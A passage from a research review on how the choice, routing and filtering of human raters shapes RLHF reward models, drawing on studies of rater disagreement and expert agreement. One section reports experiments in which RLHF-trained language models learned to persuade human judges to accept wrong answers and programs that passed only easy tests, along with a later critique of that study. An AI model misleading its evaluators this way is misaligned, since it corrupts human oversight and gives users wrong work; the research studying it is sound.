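With these preferences, the winner changes when group A's share passes about 45%. The open pool was already close to that point, so small decisions could change the winner. A lenient pass mark of 12 out of 20 would have produced a pool that was 47% A and a practical tie, with p at about 0.51. Aggregation also affects the margin. If three raters from the qualified pool judged each pair and the developer kept only the majority choice, the frank answer would win 71% of the time instead of 64%.

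How far the main model moves depends on the penalty for drifting from its earlier version. In the standard solution that Shirali and colleagues set out, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model could give only these two answers and started out giving them equally often. With β at 1, after training it would give the frank answer 47%, 64% or 31% of the time under the three arrangements, the same percentages as the raters. With β at 0.1, the figures would be 23%, more than 99% and less than 1%. With a weak penalty, a modest majority among raters can therefore lead the model to give the same answer almost every time.

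The example assumes two groups that are far apart, and real groups may be much closer. But filters of this kind do change outcomes in real data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### The Borda count

With only two possible answers, a reward model gives the higher score to the one preferred in most of the judgments. With three or more, the outcome is less obvious because different groups may put different answers first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model then ranks the answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule.

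They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that a judgment will favour it over another answer. The count ranges from near 0 for an answer that nearly always loses to near 1 for one that nearly always wins. They prove that Bradley-Terry training gives a higher reward to answer a than to answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

The reason lies in the point where training settles. Leaving aside a small technical term, the best-fitting rewards satisfy this equation for every answer a, with the sums running over all the other answers c:

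Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula and p(a, c) is the rate at which judgments favour a over c. The left side is the total wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the total in the data. An answer with more total wins needs a higher reward to make the two sides equal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant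 to pay for college.

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose that 80% of the customers are high-income and lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points (the points are invented). Mentioning the grant then benefits customers by 1.2 points on average. But the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

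Whether this is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda count and the average agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. So ordinary carelessness shouldn't change the ranking much if there is enough data. Problems arise when people's reactions depend on what the answer contains, as with the grant.

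### When the mix of raters depends on the prompt

The college company could reverse its result by routing every question about financial aid to low-income customers. The information about the grant would then win. The theorem does not cover routing, so any claim about how it would apply there is an inference from its proof and assumptions.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also draws the hidden context of every judgment from a single distribution. Gölz and colleagues make a similar assumption in their later analysis, treating each rater as a fresh draw from one population. They also consider one prompt at a time. With routing, the share from group A becomes a function of the prompt x:

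p(x) = q(x)·pA(x) + (1 − q(x))·pB(x)

If the assignment depends only on the prompt, the theorem should still hold for each prompt separately, so the reward model learns the Borda ranking of whichever pool received that prompt. But the scores for different prompts no longer all come from one electorate. In the invented example, suppose questions about personal debt go to the qualified pool, which is 72% A, and each group feels the same about frankness on debt as on dying. The reward model will favour frank answers about debt and cautious ones about death. Someone who studied the model might conclude that people want frankness about debt and caution about death, although the whole difference would come from the assignment.

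Escalation can mix groups of raters even within one prompt. Suppose generalists judge most pairs, but a pair on which they disagree goes to a physician. Physicians might then compare the frank answer with the cautious one, while generalists compare each of them with a third answer. The equation above would still balance, since it uses only a win rate for each pair, and an answer's score would still rise with its average win rate. But that average would combine the two groups' views in proportions that nobody chose.

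Escalation may also collect more judgments on some pairs than on others, which would also break the assumption about equal chances. How often each answer appears can decide the ranking. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equally common types of rater and three answers. When the third answer's share of the sampled answers rose from 2% to 4%, the other two swapped places in the ranking, and this would happen even with infinite data. Gölz and colleagues show that for some ways of choosing pairs, the loss in average benefit compared with the best possible model has no upper limit. Both results rely on worst cases or constructed examples, so they don't show how often real pipelines have this problem.

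### Why raters and prompts need to overlap

A developer might try to correct for routing afterwards by estimating how each pool of raters differs and subtracting the difference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains when this is possible, treating preference data like a medical trial. The treatment is a prompt with its two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a simple comparison of recovery rates will mislead because the patients differ as well as the treatments, a problem statisticians call confounding.

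Preference data can have the same problem. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more questions about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers full of technical terms. The data will then show a preference for technical answers to niche questions, which a layperson with the same question might not share. The confounding arises here because the raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022. Routing creates the same dependence between raters and prompts, but because the developer or vendor chooses which raters see which prompts.

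To remove the confounding, a developer has to know which kind of rater made each judgment, and every kind of rater must have some chance of judging every kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the exact prompts can differ between kinds of rater, as long as there is overlap in the features of the text that affect people's preferences, such as topic or tone, and the reward model captures all of those features.

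More data can't replace overlap between raters, and a formula from educational testing helps show why. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it to study human and AI raters who score summaries. The log-odds of a higher score depend on the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, with further terms for the aspect being judged and the step on the scale. Suppose one rater scores summaries 1 to 50 and another scores 51 to 100. If you add one point to the first rater's severity and one point to the quality of each of the first 50 summaries, every predicted score stays the same. You therefore can't tell a strict rater with good summaries from a lenient rater with poor ones, however many summaries each rater scores. You could if both raters scored some of the same summaries.

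A rater's general severity cancels out when two answers are compared, because a strict rater marks both down, but a preference for frankness does not. In the invented example, the gap is −0.82 for the specialist team on end-of-life prompts and +0.59 for the qualified pool on debt prompts. The gaps might differ because the subjects call for different answers or because the pools have different preferences. If the developer sent some end-of-life prompts to the qualified pool and the gap there was also +0.59, the pools would account for all of the difference. An auditor could make the same comparison wherever both pools rated prompts on the same subject.

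Outsiders can rarely do this with existing data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to analysis do not reliably include rater identifiers, and that detailed routing logs are often missing.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's public preference data, which has separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, to test the effect of lost overlap. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels showing how each set might be judged under the other objective. Using these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one kind of rater for each objective and varied how often each kind received its usual prompts. They trained three reward model designs and included the applicable objective as an input with every judgment.

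When each kind of rater saw only its usual prompts, the reward models predicted 64% to 68% of choices correctly on new prompts of the usual kind, but only 54% to 55% on prompts of the other kind, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers assigned prompts at random, accuracy on the other kind rose to between 60% and 64%. The best design reached 59% when a tenth of the judgments were on prompts the rater didn't usually see. Routing between human pools may do less damage, because the objectives in this experiment conflict more sharply than the tastes of two groups of people usually would. But it may also do more, because ordinary reward models don't receive the helpful information about who is judging.

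### Prompts that nobody judged

Liu and colleagues describe how a reward model scores answers to prompts that no rater has seen. A language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers called features (4,096 in one version of Meta's LLaMA model). In the simplest design, the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and training chooses the weights that best explain the recorded choices.

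The reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so judgments on one subject affect scores on others. If the specialist team's choices on end-of-life prompts lower the weight of a feature that tracks bluntness, blunt answers lose reward wherever that feature appears. This could include answers about a dementia diagnosis or a failing business, which the team never judged.

The influence can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose a very crude reward model has a single feature, frankness, and trains on 1,000 comparisons about dying from the specialist team and 3,000 about debt from the qualified pool (again, invented figures). With only one weight, it can't treat the two subjects differently, so it learns the overall rate, about 0.56. The frank answer now wins by 0.24 on both subjects, and the developer's use of specialists for dying hasn't visibly changed which answer wins.

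*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this. When no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the data, training finds the closest fit to the observed preference rates, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often. A small expert pool can therefore lose influence simply because other pools produce more data. A real reward model has enough features to learn that people want frankness about debt and caution about death. How it scores answers on a new subject then depends on whether that subject's features are more like those of debt or those of death.

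A reward model may also learn irrelevant cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models spurious cues such as text format. If two rater pools disagree about frankness and the frank answers in one batch contain more lists, a reward model could learn to reward lists.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured how well preferences carry over between datasets. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on the same general-purpose prompts. The model trained on matching data agreed with the test labels 82% of the time, and the two trained mainly on safety comparisons reached 74% and 75%. Much of what a model learns from raters on one kind of prompt therefore applies to another. But another AI model supplied the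 test labels, and much of the agreement was probably about general quality, on which most people would agree anyway, so the result is weaker evidence about contested preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a case where the preferences conflict. They trained three reward models on Anthropic's data, one on the helpfulness judgments, one on the harmlessness judgments and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, and the harmlessness model did so less than 4% of the time. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to an ordinary request. The combined model was fairly accurate on helpfulness, at 68%, but still scored the harmful response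 higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. In this data the raters' instructions differed rather than the raters themselves, but the reward model receives neither as an input, so a difference between rater pools could produce the same kind of failure.

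## How much do labels and models change when the raters change?

The invented example of the frank and cautious answers assumed two groups of raters with very different tastes. Real groups might be so alike that it hardly matters which one a developer hires. Several experiments have tested this by giving the same material to different people, and at least one then trained models on the results.

### Two pools, the same answers

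Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues had used to study why raters disagree. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, so Jha could compare the labels a developer would have gotten from each group.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so a developer needs a rule for turning a split into one label. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the pairs, depending on the rule Jha applied. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, which needed no rule. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one pool called a tie. The two pools picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

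The results were similar for MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Its authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same comparisons, and both groups were internally unanimous on 246 of them. The two groups' labels differed on 30.5% of these, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

The 9.2% is a fair estimate of how many clear-cut labels would change if a developer hired the other pool, but it doesn't reliably show how much experts' and crowdworkers' preferences differ. With only two raters per pool, chance alone can produce a figure like that. Suppose every rater in both pools has an 80% chance of picking answer A. Two experts will then both pick B 4% of the time, and so will two crowdworkers. When each pool is unanimous, the two pools will pick opposite winners 11% of the time, even though their preferences are identical. Jha does not separate this effect from a real difference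 between the pools.

The DICES dataset largely avoids this problem by having many more raters. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgments of every conversation. They counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. An in-house safety expert also labeled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label.

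The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Careless mistakes would probably not be so one-sided, and chance seldom changes the majority of 104 people unless the vote is close. If a developer replaced this crowd with these experts, the safety standard would be much stricter, and about 105 conversations would move from safe to unsafe.

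But the experts belonged to the team that writes the guidelines for raters, so some of that gap may exist because they were applying company policy that the crowd knew less well. The researchers also chose conversations meant to cause trouble, and the two groups would presumably disagree much less about ordinary requests.

### Why a stable ranking is weak evidence

Despite the reversals, Jha's two rater pools ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order, and the same happened with the six models in MT-Bench. A company that only wants to know which of its models is best might conclude that the choice of raters doesn't matter. A ranking averages over thousands of pairs, so if experts favour a model on some pairs and crowdworkers favour it on others, most of the differences cancel.

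Jha shows that six models are too few to support this conclusion. Changing the rater pool shifted each model's win rate by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. From the top of the ranking down, the gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of trading places, but did not. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs and ranked the models again, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples.

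Ranking more models over the same range leaves smaller gaps between them. Jha calculated that changing the rater pool would move at least one model in the ranking with a probability of 86% for ten models and above 99.9% for 20. This assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with six models. Even if the true probabilities are a good deal lower, the unchanged order in MultiPref reflects how far apart those models were more than it reflects the raters.

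For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 models about subjects of their own choosing and scored the replies. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, LLaMA-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States.

Part of this movement is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also gave quite different rankings. Part may come from the prompts, which PRISM's participants wrote themselves, as Anthropic's workers did. A model could rank lower in one region because people there asked about things it handled badly. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing neutral, value-laden and controversial conversations, but could not remove it. However, people still preferred different answers to groups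 of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from their American sample, picked the model those 100 had rated highest on average, and looked at how everybody else had rated it. When all 100 were men, the choice tended to be worse for the population than when the 100 were representative. When all 100 were white, the choice was better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, a harm that a developer tracking only the average score would miss.

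The simulation applies most directly to companies that use ratings to decide which version of a model to release. Neither the simulation nor Jha's study involved training a model. Jha conjectures that reward models would inherit the differences between pools because they learn from individual labels rather than from an average over all of them. That is plausible, but a reward model also averages over similar prompts, so the reversals would matter mainly if the pools differed consistently, for instance if experts regularly preferred shorter answers.

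Jha did test one use of individual labels, checking AI judges against people. Three open-weight models agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A company that reports how often its AI judge agrees with humans will therefore get a somewhat better figure if the humans are crowdworkers. This effect is small compared with the same judges' sensitivity to answer order. They reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers were swapped.

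### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer can also change a pool by removing people from it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing raters whose judgments seem unstable. The study used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 150 prompts. A hundred people each scored all of them from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nearly two-thirds of the prompts came from the middle of the range, because Li and colleagues wanted cases on which people disagree.

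To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied across random, same-sized sets of prompts. They then split the raters at the median ratio. They repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the full group, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

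The paper's headline figure of 18.6% reversed verdicts, mentioned earlier, is probably the sum of two results in its appendix. When only the more consistent half of the raters voted, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) flipped. When only the less consistent half voted, 11 flipped, which brings the total to 28, or 18.7%. Removing inconsistent raters therefore appears to change about 11% of verdicts, and that is with half the pool removed and a dataset that other researchers had filled with borderline cases. Two halves chosen at random would presumably also disagree on a few of these prompts.

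The direction of the change may matter more than its size. The more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. A developer that filtered for these raters to improve data quality would also make its model more cautious, perhaps without intending to.

It is also doubtful that the filter mainly removes error. It treats widely varying scores within a theme as inconsistency, but PluriHarms prompts on the same theme range from benign to dangerous. A careful rater who gives 10 to a harmless question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one therefore looks inconsistent, while a rater who gives 85 to anything that mentions self-harm looks consistent. If many "consistent" raters judged by subject in this way, that could help explain why they were stricter.

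Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence that raters' scores are unstable, from three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, another person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

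A difference between two rater pools has to be compared with how much the ratings would change if the same people rated everything twice, which few studies report. A developer also could not use raters' backgrounds to identify the inconsistent ones in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from demographic, political and psychological traits and found almost no connection.

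### Models trained on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also measured how differences between raters affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, using a five-point scale. The study covered 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs, with about three raters each, and the raters did not all agree on 85% of the pairs.

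Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train separate models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven base models of different sizes.

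Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. Training on a group's ratings for either toxicity or emotional awareness did not noticeably change the model's score on the other.

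GPT-4o-mini supplied those scores. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and its random mistakes should mostly average out over many answers, but a consistent bias would not. If it happens to score emotional awareness much as white liberals would, models trained on white liberals' ratings will score well for that reason. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the trained models behaved differently, but weak evidence that one group's ratings produced a more emotionally aware model than another's.

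The statistics may also make the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers pooled results across the seven base models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. If the women in the study happened to be unusually strict, all seven models would have shifted in the same direction. Comparing models trained on two random halves of the raters would have shown how large a difference to expect by chance.

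Ali and colleagues got larger effects by keeping all the raters and changing how they handled disagreement. They tested this by training models on the toxicity ratings prepared in five ways.

| How the researchers handled several ratings of one answer | Change in toxicity, compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −24.2 points |
| Averaged them | −22.9 points |
| Took the majority | −15.8 points |
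| Took the first rater's | −14.6 points |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −3.9 points |

Some of the difference between methods probably reflects the amount of data. Full agreement was rare, so requiring it would have left roughly 15% of the answers to train on, while keeping every rating preserved all 5,475. Averaging and majority voting are a fairer comparison, since each produces at most one label per answer. The gap between them is about 7 points, twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Replacing the five-point scale with a two-point one made the reduction in toxicity 4.4 points smaller, so the scale mattered about as much as the raters' gender.

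For this material, the method of settling disagreements, such as majority vote, mattered more than which groups the raters came from. The ranking could be different for other subjects, since most people in both countries probably agree about the worst gender-related insults. All of the training reduced toxicity, whoever supplied the ratings.

### How little traits predict

Several careful studies have found that knowing a rater's age, gender or politics helps very little in predicting their judgments. It should help if the choice of rater matters because different kinds of people want different things.

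Li and colleagues asked their 100 PluriHarms raters for ten demographic facts and tested their values, empathy and moral outlook. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits, such as education together with concern for others, were included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Traits could explain only a limited share because most of the variation was between prompts, and a rater's background can't explain why a question about the weather scores lower than one about poison. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation were not useful predictors on their own. The strongest predictors of high scores were experience of online abuse and frequent use of social media.

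In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test, using 2,614 raters and about 147,000 labels from five datasets, including DICES. They trained a language model, built like many reward models, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an ID number for the rater.

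When the researchers tested the models on new texts rated by familiar raters, the traits helped somewhat and the identification number helped much more. For raters the models had never seen, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The traits seem to have helped in the first test mainly by identifying individual raters. If only one rater in a dataset is an Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, a model can learn her rating habits from the description without learning anything about Asian women.

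Other researchers have had more success with demographics. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding raters' demographics reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 10%, and adding both demographics and survey answers reduced it by 22%. Adding rater ID numbers to the demographics made the predictions worse, the opposite of what Orlikowski and colleagues might have expected.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model with separate parts that can specialize in the judgments of different demographic groups. On a dataset of toxic comments with more than 17,000 raters, it outperformed all the models it was compared with for every group. On DICES, where demographic traits predicted little, a general language model did better. Between 40% and 92% of the raters in each test had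 also appeared in training, so these results don't contradict the finding that demographic traits fail to predict the judgments of raters the model wasn't trained on.

These studies may disagree because they average over texts unrelated to the trait. A rater's religion is unlikely to affect a judgment about a recipe, but could affect one about blasphemy. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that the effect of a rater's group depends on its relationship to the group that a text is about. Their model takes both groups as inputs, and they report better predictions on two toxicity datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues also note earlier work in which effects were strongest when the two groups matched, as with gay and transgender raters judging homophobic comments. A routing rule can create or prevent such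 matches on the prompts where they matter.

A trait can also be a poor predictor of individual choices and still determine which answer wins. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other prefer the frank answer. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variation in choices, and guessing each person's choice from their group would be wrong 40% of the time. Yet the winner would depend on which group the developer hired from. A trait this weak can change the winner only when opinion is closely divided.

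The evidence suggests that people within a demographic group vary too much for a developer to know which preferences it is getting when it hires by group. The strong effect of the rater's identification number suggests that, in a small pool, which individuals are included may matter more than which groups they belong to. When about 20 workers supply 80% of the data, as at Anthropic in 2022, replacing three or four of them could change the labels on some subjects while leaving the pool's demographic profile almost the same.

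A developer can't safely estimate the effect of a different pool by simulating the raters with an AI model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation among simulated people. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and as much as 67% of the simulated variation. A developer that relied on simulated raters would probably greatly overestimate how much demographic routing matters.

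### The missing experiment

The human experiments above change who the raters are or what happens to their ratings, but none keeps the same raters and changes the rule for assigning prompts to them. A limited literature search in December 2026 found no published study that did this with human raters and then trained models on the results, though one may exist. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment on overlap came close, but its raters were simulated.

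Researchers have worked on the related problem of finding a good rule for assigning raters. Liu and colleagues review methods that estimate each rater's reliability and send a comparison to the person whose answer should be most informative for the reward model. Many of these methods assume a rater is equally expert on every subject. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes one method that selects the text and the rater together, and another that selects raters to represent a range of views. Choosing a rule for efficient learning is different from measuring how much a model would change if it were trained under another reasonable rule.

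An experiment comparing routing rules would need one set of raters, one set of prompts and at least two rules, such as random assignment and assignment by professional background. It would also need a second random assignment, to show how much two models differ when their data differ only by chance. The results from Ali and colleagues give a rough idea of the average effect to expect. Replacing all of the women's ratings with men's moved toxicity by 3.4 points, and most routing rules would change the mix of raters less than that. The effect could still be much larger on a few prompts where raters are closely divided, but this would barely change an average score.

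## Do domain experts settle contested prompts?

When raters can't tell which of two answers is right, the obvious remedy is to give the prompt to someone who knows the subject. The Cheems project matched prompts to annotators' expertise, and the contractor who objected to Google's stricter skip rule wanted specialist prompts to go to specialists. Sending prompts to experts can clearly reduce error. But if well-informed people want different answers to a prompt, whether experts can settle it depends on why they disagree.

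### What non-experts miss

Training on human approval rewards answers for looking right. If raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, training won't discourage it and may even make it harder to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average). The researchers then trained the models with RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs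 with a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the ten computing students had ten minutes per program. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the outputs from after training, although those outputs were hardly any more accurate. On the reading questions, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. When the researchers instead trained on correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

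Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the setup. The training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, but it might learn to sound correct. The researchers reran the reading task with the general reward model, full passages, a newer base model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward and accuracy now increased together. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments.

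*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because human judges with little time can't check a long document either.

The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But neither side disputes that approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The judges in this experiment lacked information and time, not credentials. The correct labels for the reading task came from three to five people who had no time limit. A generalist with an hour and the source document may judge some prompts better than an expert with three minutes.

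*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) gives more direct evidence that accurate labels matter in medicine. It trained two copies of a small model on medical calculations, one with a benchmark's original labels and one with recomputed labels. On 50 test questions that physicians had labeled, the copy trained on recomputed labels averaged 51.9% late in training and the other averaged 38.4%, though the test was small. Because medical calculations have right answers, the result supports using experts to reduce error but isn't evidence about contested prompts.

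Some developers skip the expert's judgment and assume that whatever an expert wrote is better. *PrivMedChat* (2026) paired each physician's reply with one from a small AI model told to act as a non-expert, and always marked the physician's as preferred. Google did something similar for part of the data behind its medical system AMIE. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes the expert response as "by default the better response." Google's researchers first rewrote AMIE's replies in the experts' shorter style. This was a sensible precaution, because *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found that a model trained to prefer reference answers copied their length without becoming more accurate.

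### How often experts agree

The two screened experts in Jha's study disagreed with each other on half the pairs, but the prompts covered many subjects. Specialists judging their own field might agree more often.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes about 61,000 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had just two graders, and the physicians passed 77% of the answers. Two people who passed answers at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict but were well short of consensus.

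Some physicians were consistently more lenient than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Physicians also disagreed about as often on cases in what seemed to be their own specialty as on other cases, which suggests that finer routing may not produce agreement. But Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that this was a weak test, because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received.

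About 82% of the variation was specific to particular cases. Chance could account for much of this, but nobody knows how much because no physician graded the same case twice. In earlier research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Psychiatrists agreed little when they rated chatbot replies about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and likelihood of harm, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. Researchers usually treat values below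 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists differed most on replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least on replies about attention deficit disorder.

The correlations make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, because they fall when the replies are similar in quality, even if the raters' scores are close together. The psychiatrists' scores for a reply were on average about half a point from their mean, and the gap between suicide and attention deficit disorder was only 0.14 points.

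Other mental health clinicians have largely agreed with each other. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians judged each conversation with a detailed rubric, and they were unanimous on about 75% of the ratings. All six clinicians worked for one company, Spring Health, and had trained on the rubric beforehand, which probably helped them agree.

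Lawyers' agreement also varies with the task. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two lawyers graded AI answers to Greek bar exam questions. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), law students, graduates and qualified lawyers judged whether technical documents complied with the European Union's AI Act. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether a simplified text kept its legal meaning. These three studies and the two on mental health report Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb is not to rely on data with an alpha below 0.67.

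| Study | What the raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Chatbot safety in conversations about suicide risk | 0.77 |
| *GreekBarBench* | Answers to bar exam questions | 0.74 |
| *AIReg-Bench* | Compliance with the AI Act | 0.65 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Mental health replies, all eight scales together | 0.15 |
| *JUDGEBERT* | Whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning | 0.10 |

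The rating scales differ, so small gaps between rows mean little, but the overall range is too wide to generalize about whether experts agree. Exam questions don't guarantee agreement either. Three legal experts who graded law exam answers for *LEXam* (2025) reached only 0.49 on a comparable measure.

### Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree because the facts are uncertain, because norms vary within their profession, or because they differ on what a user is owed.

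HealthBench provides some evidence about uncertain facts, because physicians had separately tagged many of its prompts for uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0% of cases when a prompt was ambiguous or left out information, but on only 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, which is close to the 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Doctors apparently can agree on how a chatbot should handle a question that has no settled medical answer yet, but they fill in a missing patient history differently. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues described the same difficulty: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

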